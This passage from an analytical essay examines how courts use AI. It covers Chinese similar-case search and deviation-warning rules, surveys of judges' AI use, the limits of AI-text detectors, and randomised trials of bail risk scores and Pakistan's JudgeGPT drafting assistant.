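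The Supreme People's Court places a heavier procedural burden on its own judges when they depart from earlier decisions. Under measures from December 2021, judges there who plan a result that conflicts with a guiding case or the court's own similar decisions must take it to a meeting of judges or to the court's judicial committee, according to CMS's *PRC Supreme People's Court Enacts New Document to Unify Standards* (2021). The rule applies only to that court and concerns conflicts with earlier decisions, whether a person or an AI system found them.

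### The 2022 opinions on AI and the 2024 database

Five months after Chen's story, the Supreme People's Court issued its national policy on AI, *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Supreme People's Court, 2022). Article 5 bars AI from deciding in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. It also gives every user the right to decline AI assistance and to stop using it at any time. That right contradicts the claim that judges must consult AI.

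Article 5 lets courts use AI results as a reference for supervising and managing trials as well as deciding them. A judge can decline to open a recommendation, but a supervisor may still look at the software's assessment of the judge's ruling. The opinions do not explain how the right to decline applies to such supervision.

In May 2024, the Supreme People's Court issued procedures for its new People's Court Case Database. Since then, courts at all levels have had to search the database when hearing a case and decide with reference to the similar cases in it. If a prosecutor or a party relies on one of those cases, the court must respond in the reasons for its judgment. Wininger (2024) translates the main articles of the procedures in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*.

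People choose what goes into the database. It held 4,338 edited cases about ten months after its launch and generally includes no more than two reference cases on any one legal point, according to Finder's *Update on the People’s Court Case Database*. Experienced judges whom Finder asked found it helpful but too small. One complained that the summaries leave out the parties' names, the case number and many of the facts, which makes the original judgment hard to trace.

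| Rule | When judges must search | What a departure requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 guidance, all courts | Mainly when the law is unclear, the case goes to a committee or a court leader asks | Reasons in the judgment, if someone relied on a guiding case |
| 2021 measures, Supreme People's Court only | Nine kinds of case | Discussion by a meeting of judges or the judicial committee |
| 2022 opinions on AI, all courts | Never | Nothing |
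| 2024 database procedures, all courts | Every case | Reasons in the judgment, if someone relied on a database case |

None of these national rules requires a judge to explain a disagreement with software, though a local court could have such a rule. Beijing's prosecutors have one that comes fairly close. The Beijing People's Procuratorate's *关于加强类案检索和案例援引的工作指引（试行）* (2023) requires a prosecutor to search for similar cases if a planned decision might conflict with earlier final decisions of the same office or a higher one.

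### How the software works

Suppose a man has stolen a phone worth 3,000 yuan from his employer. He has no criminal record, he has confessed, and he has returned the phone. The employer owed him two months' wages.

In the process Xu and colleagues describe, staff scan the papers in such a case or receive them electronically, and software reads the text and sorts it into a digital file. The software can then recommend laws and similar cases, using a knowledge base that the courts built from legal rules and past decisions, partly by having people label them. It will probably match the theft to earlier ones by the value, the clean record, the confession and the return of the phone. It may miss the unpaid wages, which matter most to the judge, if nobody labelled past cases for them.

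Courts can also get a warning when a ruling departs from the usual result. Yang (2021), in *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable*, lists "early warning of judgment deviation" among the Supreme People's Court's tools for uniform rulings. Software of this kind has to work out a normal range from similar cases and compare the judge's sentence with it. If past thieves like this one got eight to twelve months and the judge drafts a sentence of four, the software flags the draft. (These sentences are invented for the example.)

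Article 10 of the 2022 opinions endorses such warnings. The English translation is garbled, but the Chinese text, the Supreme People's Court's *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), plainly refers to how far a ruling deviates. The article sets no threshold and does not require the judge to answer a warning. It also does not specify who receives one, but supervisors are probably meant to, because the article deals with court management and lists the warnings alongside tools for detecting corruption.

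The time savings are largest in drafting. Shenzhen's courts introduced an AI-assisted trial system in 2023 that covers case filing, document review, hearings, drafting and 85 other workflows, according to China Daily (2025), a state newspaper. The newspaper reports that the system follows the Supreme People's Court's templates, proofreads automatically, and has cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes, but it does not specify which documents. Five minutes is plenty for a summons, but too short for a judge to produce a full judgment and check it against the file.

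Hainan's High People's Court uses AI to help draft judgments. Judgments take 70% less time to write and procedural documents 90% less, according to the Blavatnik School of Government (2025).

The claims from Xu and colleagues come directly from the court system, and the Shenzhen and Hainan figures probably do too. They all measure time, not how often judges follow a recommendation, change a sentence after a warning or rewrite a draft. Data on those decisions would be much more informative about delegated judgment.

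The official position has barely changed since 2022, though the tools have improved greatly. In September 2025, Liu Guixiang, a judge of the Supreme People's Court, warned of bias, lack of transparency and privacy leaks and insisted that humans make the final decisions (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). Li Bin, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told Caixin that judges should review the details of a case themselves instead of relying on AI summaries, and called for detailed guidelines on how courts use AI (Caixin Global, March 2026, *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms*).

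### What a busy judge would do

The rule that foreign readers thought China had is still worth analysing, because any court could adopt it. Suppose the judge in the theft case can accept the usual eight months without explanation, but must write one to impose four months.

Let *q* be how confident the judge is that four months is the right sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *V* be the number of extra hours the judge would willingly work to avoid passing the wrong sentence, and *c* the number of hours the explanation takes. Choosing four months is then worth *qV* − *c* to the judge, and choosing eight is worth (1 − *q*)*V*. The judge departs from the usual sentence only if

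*q* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*V*)

Suppose a judge would work five extra hours to get the sentence right. If explaining a departure takes one hour, the judge will depart from the system's recommendation only when more than 60% sure that departing is right. If it takes three hours, the judge has to be more than 80% sure, so a judge who is 70% sure that the man deserves four months will still give him eight. If it takes five hours, the judge will never depart.

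These numbers are made up, and conscientious judges will often do the extra work anyway. But the pressure is greatest on judges with the most cases, who have the least time. It also starts before a judge has reached a view, because there is little reason to think hard about whether the unpaid wages justify a lighter sentence if acting on the answer will take an afternoon.

The man's lawyer would have trouble noticing any of this, because the judgment would give respectable reasons for eight months and omit that the judge had thought four months was probably right. Software can determine the substance of a decision in this way even when the judge writes all of the reasons.

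The effect could also grow over time. Apart from guiding cases, the 2020 guidance gives priority to cases from the previous three years. If judges impose eight months because the software presents eight as normal, their rulings become the similar cases that later judges see. Within a few years, most of the cases used for comparison would have been decided under the same pressure, and a four-month sentence would look even more unusual.

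China's actual rules create weaker and more varied incentives. The 2020 guidance mostly burdens judges who treat the law as unclear, because those who treat it as clear can usually skip the search and the report. A court must respond to a guiding case even if it follows the case, although agreement is surely easier to write up. The 2024 procedures add a career incentive by counting the use of database cases in judging toward the evaluation of a court's case quality. Finder reports that it should also count in a judge's own performance review.

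Judges can also comply without changing their minds, because they choose the search terms and can keep searching until they find a case that supports their view. Zhu and Hong (2024), in *The Practical Path of the Similar Judicial Case Retrieval Mechanism*, warn that strict and cumbersome rules could turn searches into a formality. They argue that judges should have to search only when the legal rule is missing or unclear, and should not have to adopt the result.

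Chinese judges seem to avoid putting unnecessary explanations in writing. In *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), Supreme People's Court Monitor predicted that judges would respond orally, where they could, to ordinary cases cited by parties, because judges are held responsible for their decisions and would want to reduce their personal risk. Fear of that risk could also push a judge toward the usual sentence, which is easier to defend later.

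### The case for making judges explain

A judge's written explanation for departing from the software's recommendation is evidence that a human thought about the case. If the judge writes that the employer owed the thief two months' wages and that the similar cases the software found involved no such debt, an appeal court can examine that reason. Courts elsewhere rarely have anything so specific. In the South African school dispute, nobody could establish how the acting judge had prepared the judgment. A report naming the platform, the search method and the results would have helped a great deal.

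A duty to explain only departures produces this evidence where it is less needed, because a judge who overrules the software has already shown some independence. A judge who accepted every recommendation for a year, with or without reading the files, would have no explanations on record.

The formula suggests requiring judges to explain agreement as well as departures. If both explanations take equally long, the burden of explaining cancels out and the judge departs whenever *q* is above one half. Explaining every agreement would take a lot of time in routine cases, so a court could require it in a random sample. A quicker option, close to an item on Quebec's checklist, is to have the judge note a provisional sentence before the software shows its own.

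China's search reports cover agreement as well as disagreement, which is a strength. But according to Supreme People's Court Monitor, they are often included in internal trial reports that the parties and their lawyers cannot see. A lawyer who suspects a poor search can only submit better cases and see how the court responds.

Supporters of uniform rulings also argue that they help guard against corruption and local pressure. Suppose a county official asks a judge to go easy on a nephew charged with theft. The judge can answer that an unusually light sentence will trigger a warning and that someone will ask why. China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System* (2022) lists supervision of judges and uniform law as the two main purposes of similar-case searches. For a defendant with no connections, a system that makes favours harder to hide may well be worth some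 loss of flexibility.

How much it helps depends on who is applying the pressure. The warning protects nobody if the supervisor who receives it is the official's friend. A court president who dislikes a planned acquittal can also order a search for similar cases. The database is better protected from local interference but depends heavily on the central authorities. According to Finder, judges of the Supreme People's Court review each case's "value orientation", as well as its law and reasoning, before it is added.

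In comments published in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*, law professor Donald Clarke said Yuan's account of how judges use cases looked like "a bureaucratic machine striving for error reduction." Reducing error is a reasonable goal for a court system where bribery and favours are a bigger danger than rigidity, but it suits the thief badly because his best argument is that his case is unlike the others.

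Generative AI weakens both the objection and the reply. If a drafting tool can explain a four-month sentence in five minutes, departing from the system's recommendation takes little extra work, and a busy judge has little reason to avoid it. But the explanation then no longer shows that the judge thought about the case, and a judge doing the county official a favour can generate one just as quickly.

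## Surveys of judges and the problem of counting undisclosed drafts

Case reports cover only the AI drafts that somebody noticed. Researchers have looked for the rest by asking judges whether they use AI and by running detection software on published text. Neither method has yet produced a reliable count of AI drafts.

### What US federal judges reported

The best survey is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026). They drew a random sample of 502 from the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges then serving, stratified so that each type was represented in proportion to its numbers. In December 2025 they emailed the sample a five-minute questionnaire, and 112 judges (22.3%) replied. Linna says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, as far as the researchers know, this was the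 first survey of a random sample of federal judges about AI.

About 62% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used one at least weekly, including 5.4% who used one daily. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most popular, followed by ChatGPT.

Judges used AI most often for research (about 30%), and 15.5% used it to review documents. Of the 110 judges who answered the question, two (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three used it to edit them. Two judges ticked "make decisions" but were not asked what they meant by it.

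The judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, with 39.8% saying their staff used it for legal research. They also reported at least as much AI drafting by staff as by themselves.

If these answers are accurate, few federal judges personally draft decisions with AI. But two judges is a very small number to extrapolate from, and by a standard calculation the true share could be as high as 6%, or more than 100 federal judges. One respondent reported having 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, so even a few judges could sign many AI drafts.

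Research and drafting also overlap, because an AI research tool can answer in finished paragraphs that a clerk can paste into an opinion. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote some court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A judge or clerk who did the same might well tick "research" on a survey.

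One in three judges permits AI use in chambers, and some of them encourage it. 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it, and 24.1% have no official policy. These categories don't reliably show what staff may do. One judge who encourages AI has a firm rule against using it to write orders or opinions, and another who formally prohibits it lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for research.

### Nonresponse and candour

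The survey's margin of error, about nine percentage points either way, accounts for chance in which judges were sampled but not for the 390 who never replied. If none of those 390 used AI, 14% of the sample would be users, and if all of them did, 91% would be. Neither extreme is plausible, but Law360's headline, *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, is safer as a statement about the judges who answered.

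Nonresponse could bias the results in either direction. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, but judges who use AI may have been more reluctant to admit it, even with a promise of confidentiality. Only six of the 51 appeal judges who received the questionnaire replied. Appeal judges' opinions bind the courts below, so the survey is weakest where an undisclosed AI draft would affect the most cases.

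Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work, although a few questions earlier they had reported using one of the listed AI tools, three of them weekly. The judges may have forgotten their earlier answers, or may have thought that a feature inside Westlaw didn't count, since the researchers chose not to define AI.

Admitting a mistake with AI could also put someone's job at risk. One judge wrote that anyone in chambers who cited invented cases could be fired, and another would seriously consider resigning after publishing an opinion with hallucinated citations. A clerk who works for such a judge has a strong reason not to disclose using a chatbot.

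The staff figures are even less reliable because judges answered for their clerks, and some wrote that they did not know whether their clerks used AI. If the researchers had surveyed Judge Julien Neals just before his chambers issued the faulty CorMedix opinion, he could honestly have answered that he banned AI and that nobody in his chambers used it.

The survey is also a year old. Some of the judges were waiting for approved tools and said they would use them, so the share who draft with AI has probably risen since.

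Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* reports that only 10 to 12% of the 135 San Diego County judges surveyed, or about 15 people, responded.

In Pakistan, far more judges report using AI. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) surveyed trial judges there for *Courts of Tomorrow* while testing JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built for the country's courts. Even in the group without access to JudgeGPT, 55% called themselves frequent users of generative AI. At the start of the study, only about 25% of judges were familiar with tools like ChatGPT.

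Chatbots may have spread that quickly. But the researchers ran the survey through the Federal Judicial Academy, which was training these judges in technology and law, so some may have exaggerated their use to please it. American judges have more reason to understate theirs. The Pakistani question also didn't separate drafting from research or define "frequent."

### How AI drafts come to light

Besides fabricated citations and admissions, leftover chatbot text can reveal an AI draft. For example, a careless judge may leave in the chatbot's offer to shorten its answer.

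Occasionally a draft turns up in the case file. In Colombia, defence lawyers found a draft judgment in the court's digital file before the closing arguments in a case about sexual offences against a child. It already contained an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year prison sentence for their client, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. The country's Supreme Court noted signs of AI in the draft and upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial.

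The timing of the draft is more damaging here than the use of AI. Some courts, such as France's Conseil d'État, openly prepare a draft before the hearing, but a trial judge who has already written a conviction and a sentence appears to have made up their mind, even if they wrote every word themselves.

Charlotin's database is the largest collection of known cases. It had nearly 250 entries in August 2025 and, according to Demir, 2,203 by October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 of the cases, somebody had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

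Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes an exception for some judicial decisions in which AI use is alleged but unconfirmed. Under these rules, a judge's own invented citation is normally included only after a higher court writes about it.

Of the database's 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, one listed a judge as a user of AI. That entry, for *H. C. v. Contreras*, also listed a lawyer as a user. A California appeal court reversed the judgment in that case. Only six of the 50 entries named the AI tool, and most of the others marked AI use as "implied."

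### A hypothetical count of known and unknown drafts

As the software improves, the number of known cases could become a misleading guide to how many decisions AI drafts. Suppose a country's courts issue 100,000 decisions a year and AI drafts the reasons in 20,000 of them. If 2% of those drafts contain a fake citation, 400 decisions are faulty. If readers notice a third of the fakes, the public learns of about 133 cases, or one for every 150 AI drafts.

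If better software cut the rate of fake citations to 0.2%, only 40 decisions would contain one, and the public would learn of about 13. A newspaper might then report that the problem had shrunk by 90%, although judges were still signing 20,000 AI drafts a year.

| Hypothetical year | AI drafts | Drafts with a fake citation | Known cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% contain a fake, readers notice a third | 20,000 | 400 | about 133 |
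| 0.2% contain a fake, readers notice a third | 20,000 | 40 | about 13 |
| The same, with twice as many AI drafts | 40,000 | 80 | about 27 |
| 2% contain a fake, readers notice two-thirds | 20,000 | 400 | about 267 |

In the third row, the number of AI drafts has doubled since the first year, but the number of known cases has fallen by 80%. In the last row, known cases have doubled with no increase in AI drafts, because more readers checked. Some of the growth in Charlotin's database may have a similar cause, since lawyers now know to check.

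Readers could also notice a smaller share of fakes as fakes become rarer. Lawyers who check 200 decisions and find nothing will probably stop checking. Software that looks up every citation automatically would tend to raise that share, but it would still count only drafts with mistakes.

### What detection software can show

Detection software analyzes the writing itself, so it can flag an AI draft even if the draft contains no errors. Pangram, the commercial detector used in several recent studies, splits a document into segments, classifies each one, and reports the share that it labels AI-generated.

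The best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, and it flagged two. It was worse at catching AI text in languages other than English, finding about 71%. A court system that works in Hindi or French could therefore expect it to miss many AI drafts.

In *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy tested 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from US federal courts between 2019 and 2026. The share flagged as containing AI text rose from essentially zero before chatbots to more than 18% in 2026. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that the detector, Pangram, flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. Litigants wrote these documents, so the 18% does not estimate how often judges use AI. But judgments from before chatbots could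 serve as a baseline for testing newer ones in the same way.

Such a study need not cost much. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that general-purpose chatbots can also detect AI-generated text with almost no false accusations. It puts the cost of using one OpenAI model at $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. Judgments would cost more to check because they are often longer than the documents in that test.

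How far to trust a detector's flag depends on how common AI drafts are. In the hypothetical court system, judges sign 80,000 decisions without AI drafts and 20,000 with them. If a detector wrongly flags one in 800 of the decisions without AI drafts and catches 71% of the AI drafts, it produces about 100 false flags and 14,200 correct ones, so more than 99% of the flagged decisions are AI drafts. If only 100 of the 100,000 decisions were AI drafts, the same detector would produce about 125 false flags and 71 correct ones, and most of the flagged decisions would not be AI drafts.

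These error rates may not hold for judgments. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's documentation says the tool isn't meant for AI translations or reference sections, and warns of problems with text extracted from PDFs. Courts mostly publish judgments as PDFs full of citations, and some are translations. The paper also points out that a detector's percentage is software output, so a result of "40% AI" doesn't establish that AI wrote 40% of the words.

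Partly edited text is harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. Both produced few false positives when only clear "AI" labels counted, but considerably more when "mixed" labels counted too. Detectors can also disagree with each other. Pangram and GPTZero gave different results on 118 of 1,000 news articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). In 108 of those, Pangram labeled the text AI and GPTZero labeled it human. A losing party could keep trying detectors until one flagged the judgment.

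The judge in the leaking-roof example, who used a chatbot to turn five bullet points into ten pages, would be an especially difficult case. *Frontier models need only one text* has a category for human ideas in AI prose, but the researchers did not score Pangram on it because Pangram defines AI-edited text differently from their benchmarks. Whether a detector should flag the ten pages depends partly on which definition is used.

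Even when a detector correctly flags AI text in a decision, it cannot show whether the judge, a clerk or a party's lawyer used the AI, whether the judge had already decided the case, or whether anyone checked the draft. A judge who wrote all the reasons and had a chatbot smooth the prose might get a higher score than one who signed, without reading it, an AI draft that a clerk had reworded.

Mehmood and colleagues are among the few researchers who have run an AI detector on judgments. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that they reviewed roughly 4,000. Among judges without JudgeGPT, the detector, Pangram, flagged 15.2% of the text on average. Some of that text probably was AI-generated, since many of these judges said they used other chatbots. Some may have been flagged in error, but it is hard to tell how much without a published false-positive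 rate for older Pakistani judgments.

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the share of text flagged by the detector was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who used JudgeGPT after training on it. One would expect an increase if the detector worked and judges drafted with the tool. But the comparison covers only 191 judges, and a joint test of the two groups with access did not rule out zero effect.

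Detectors are more useful for studying trends. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran Pangram on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. The flagged share rose from near zero in 2021 to an average of 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones in 2026. They advise anyone publishing such results to emphasize overall trends and corroboration rather than confident claims about single documents.

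A court administration could test a random sample of judgments for AI-written text every year, compare the results with those for judgments from before 2022, and publish the rate without naming judges. This would give a far better estimate than counting embarrassing mistakes, but it wouldn't show how many judges had delegated their decisions.

### The footnote about Judge Rodriguez

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later took the Mississippi case away from Judge Henry Wingate, raised a suspicion of AI use that it could not prove. The case, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, was an appeal from a ruling by Judge Xavier Rodriguez of San Antonio, who also co-wrote the survey.

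Judge Edith Jones noted in the Fifth Circuit's opinion that the district judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI to help with a case on Texas election law. "Whether it was this case is uncertain," she wrote, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*. She added that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools." The other two judges on the panel joined her opinion.

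JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, which is critical of the footnote, describes it as targeting Rodriguez and questioning whether he had used AI inappropriately. Jones had some reason for concern, because election cases are politically sensitive and a losing side that learns a judge used AI on one will naturally wonder how much. But the footnote doesn't identify a false quotation, an invented case, or anything else in the ruling that AI might have written. It puts a suspicion about a judge into a published opinion, yet acknowledges that the suspicion may concern a different case.

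Rodriguez has said publicly that he does his own preparation and treats AI as an extra set of eyes. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes decides a case and then has AI draft the ruling. If he did that here, notes he made before opening the software could show that he had decided first, but an appeal court doesn't normally see a judge's notes.

The panel knew about Rodriguez's use of AI only because he had talked about it. The footnote would not have mentioned a judge who used AI in the same way but never gave an interview. The survey closed about two months before the opinion came out, so the judges who answered it had not yet seen a colleague criticized for being open, but those who receive the next questionnaire will have seen it.

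## Experiments and field studies on scores, explanations and machine-written drafts

Surveys and detectors can suggest how many judges use AI, but they can't show whether a judge would have decided a case differently without it. To find that out, researchers provide a tool to some judges, or in some cases, but not others. They have done this with risk scores in several American courts, and in Pakistan with a chatbot that helps judges research and write. No published experiment appears to have given one group of judges a risk score and another group a full AI draft in the same case.

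### How to measure automation bias

A judge can reach the same result as a machine without relying on it. Suppose a tool makes recommendations in 100 bail cases and the judge's decisions match 75 of them. If 70 would have matched anyway, the tool changed a net of about five decisions.

Automation bias is harder to measure than influence, because it concerns advice that the judge should have rejected. If 20% of judges make a mistake unaided and 50% make it when a tool recommends it, the tool has raised the error rate by 30 percentage points. A study therefore needs a comparison group without the tool and a way to tell when the tool was wrong. Most court studies have the comparison group, but it is hard to tell in them when the tool was wrong.

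### Risk scores in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes a risk score that Virginia's courts began using statewide in 2002 when sentencing people for drug, theft and fraud offences. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points on a worksheet. If the total fell below a cutoff, they ticked a box on the cover sheet to recommend an alternative to jail or prison, or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison. The state originally set the cutoff to pick out the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk.

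The courts mailed the worksheets and final sentences to a state commission, so the researchers could compare each recommendation with the outcome. Fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tick itself mattered by comparing people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. The two groups were almost alike apart from the tick. Those with a tick were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

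Some of that effect may have come from paperwork. Virginia judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the recommended range, and a tick widened that range to include the alternative punishment. A judge could therefore follow or ignore a tick without explanation, but had to write a justification to give the same lenient sentence to a defendant without a tick. The judge in the Chinese theft example faced a similar burden.

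The score's influence seemed to fade over the years, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Many of the judges' departures from the score were probably deliberate. Young people got high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges tend to treat youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. Simulations suggest that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the score. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

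The main weakness of the Virginia evidence is that nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, in which the prosecutor often negotiated the sentence. A departure from the score may therefore have been the prosecutor's choice more than the judge's.

### Two randomised trials of a bail score

The best evidence on scores comes from trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A local formula converts the ratings into a recommendation to require cash bail or release the person without it.

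In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the PSA printout only if the case number was even, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They could calculate the recommendation even where the judge never saw it, so they knew how often the judge's decisions matched it without the printout.

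Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a larger trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The Utah judges decided without a hearing. They had the charges, a police statement of a paragraph or two, and whatever criminal record they chose to look up.

| Trial | Departures when the judge did not see the recommendation | Departures when the judge saw it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
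| Dane County, 1,891 cases | 30.1% | 24.5% | 5.6 points |
| Utah, 9,855 cases | 57.7% | 51.7% | 6.0 points |

The two effects are almost the same size, although in Dane County the PSA was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, and in Utah the judges were much harsher than the PSA. When the PSA recommended release in Utah, judges required cash bail in about 80% of cases where they hadn't seen the recommendation and 72% where they had. Seeing the recommendation moved judges slightly towards it in both places, but they still often disagreed with it.

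The Utah result is a little surprising, because a judge with so little information in the file has less basis for disagreeing with a score. Visa officers and other officials who decide from files might also defer to scores less than expected, though Utah's judges had long experience of setting bail and did not have to follow the score.

It is harder to tell whether the score improved decisions, because when a judge requires cash bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have behaved well if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the two groups instead of assessing each decision.

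Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 700 people, of whom 560 behave well and 140 don't. With the score, they release 720, of whom 575 behave well and 145 don't. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Judges with the score released 15 more of these people, so they must have wrongly jailed about 15 fewer. They also made five more mistaken releases, which leaves about ten fewer errors overall. Researchers can calculate this without knowing which of the jailed defendants would have behaved well.

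In the real Dane County data, this method found no significant improvement in the judges' error rate. Following the PSA automatically would have produced more errors than letting the judges decide without it, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well.

### Whether judges simply ignore machines

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored a scoring tool for sentencing that the state introduced in 2020. It argues that individual judges' distrust of the tool does not explain why.

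Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores and concluded that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found no sign of over-reliance and think this should calm fears of automation bias. (They say that Dane County judges who received the score followed it 70% of the time. In the published table that figure belongs to the judges who didn't see it. Those who did agreed about 75% of the time.)

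Laboratory studies have found similar results. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

This is good evidence that judges don't do whatever a machine tells them. But the review excludes tools that generate documents, so it would be a mistake to apply its reassuring result to AI drafts. Disregarding a draft takes more work than disregarding a score, because the judge then has to write the decision that the draft would have supplied.

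Judges can also be very receptive to advice in other forms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also cite experiments in which professional judges were prone to the anchoring that Quebec's guidelines warn about. The source and form of a recommendation may matter as much as whether judges receive one. A prosecutor, for example, usually gives reasons and appears in court regularly.

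### What an explanation adds

The scores in these trials came with some explanation. The PSA printout listed the facts behind the ratings, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. In Virginia, the judge saw a ticked box and had to turn the pages to find the points. Both PSA trials gave the judge either the whole printout or nothing, so they can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

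Showing a judge the list of factors behind a risk score could help or do harm. If the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates a man 5 out of 6 for the risk of missing court, partly because of a missed hearing that belongs to someone else with the same name, a judge who sees the list can ask him about the hearing and quickly correct the error, which she couldn't find from the score alone. But the list also makes the score look well supported, so a judge who doesn't ask may trust it more than she would a bare number.

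An explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less effort than doing the work again. A reader can quickly check a citation that links to the right paragraph, but checking a summary of a 60-page witness statement requires reading the statement.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI's legal work, makes a similar distinction. A reader can catch an invented case or a misquoted source by checking what the draft cites, but can find a missing authority or fact only by redoing the task. The paper concludes that reading the output cannot satisfy a duty to review it, "even in principle." That is right for omissions, but a judge usually has some protection that the argument leaves out. The losing side's lawyer has told the court which cases and facts matter, so the judge can check the draft for each of them. In an undefended case or a visa office, nobody has supplied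 that list.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 206 law students. Some received AI-written summaries of legal complaints, and others received the complaints themselves with AI highlighting. Readers of a highlighted complaint can still see the sentences the AI did not mark, whereas a summary omits them. The experiment studied how efficiently the students worked, not whether they noticed mistakes. Repeating it with a few planted errors could show which kind of help lets readers catch more of them.

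### A trial of AI drafting help in Pakistan

Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups to test JudgeGPT, a generative AI tool. One group of 1,197 received the tool and a course on how to use it, 180 judges received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, picks the ten most relevant passages, and passes them to the model along with the question. The answer has footnotes that open the passages, so the judge can easily check its citations.

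Judges with the tool and the specific course sent about 212 more prompts than the group without the tool, while judges with the tool and the general course sent only about 25 more. The specific course also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarize text, and fewer to write whole passages or answer open legal questions.

Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, where about a fifth of the judges had taken the course, the estimated gain was 6.3%, or 1,848 cases a year. Appeals per thousand cases fell very slightly.

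This is a large gain for a chatbot. If all of it came from the trained judges, each would have resolved roughly 30% more cases. They didn't report significantly more hours of research or a heavier workload, so they must have spent less time on each case. They had little time to spare, since the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on research and writing, or about 37 minutes per case.

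The result may reflect higher productivity, as Mehmood and colleagues interpret it, but judges would also resolve more cases in the same hours if they had started signing drafts with little checking. The trial's main test for this is the appeal rate, which is a weak test because a losing party who doesn't notice an error has less reason to appeal. The data also end about nine months after the judges started the course and cover only appeals within the district courts. It may take years to learn how often higher courts overturn these decisions.

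The researchers also had GPT choose the better of two opinions by the same judge, one from before the trial and one from after it. GPT chose the later opinion in about 59% of pairs from judges with the tool and the specific course, compared with 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed a sample agreed with GPT about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. These results are decent evidence that the opinions read at least as well as before, but much weaker evidence that they were right, since an assessor who sees only the opinion cannot tell which evidence it leaves out.

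Writing with a model might change a judge's own views. Language models tend to be more socially progressive than many of their users, so the researchers also scored the opinions for bias against women and in favour of Islam. Access to JudgeGPT made little difference to either. This is mildly reassuring, but attitudes to gender and religion are long-standing and firmly held. A draft could probably more easily change a judge's view of whether a witness is lying, which the judge may have formed only an hour earlier.

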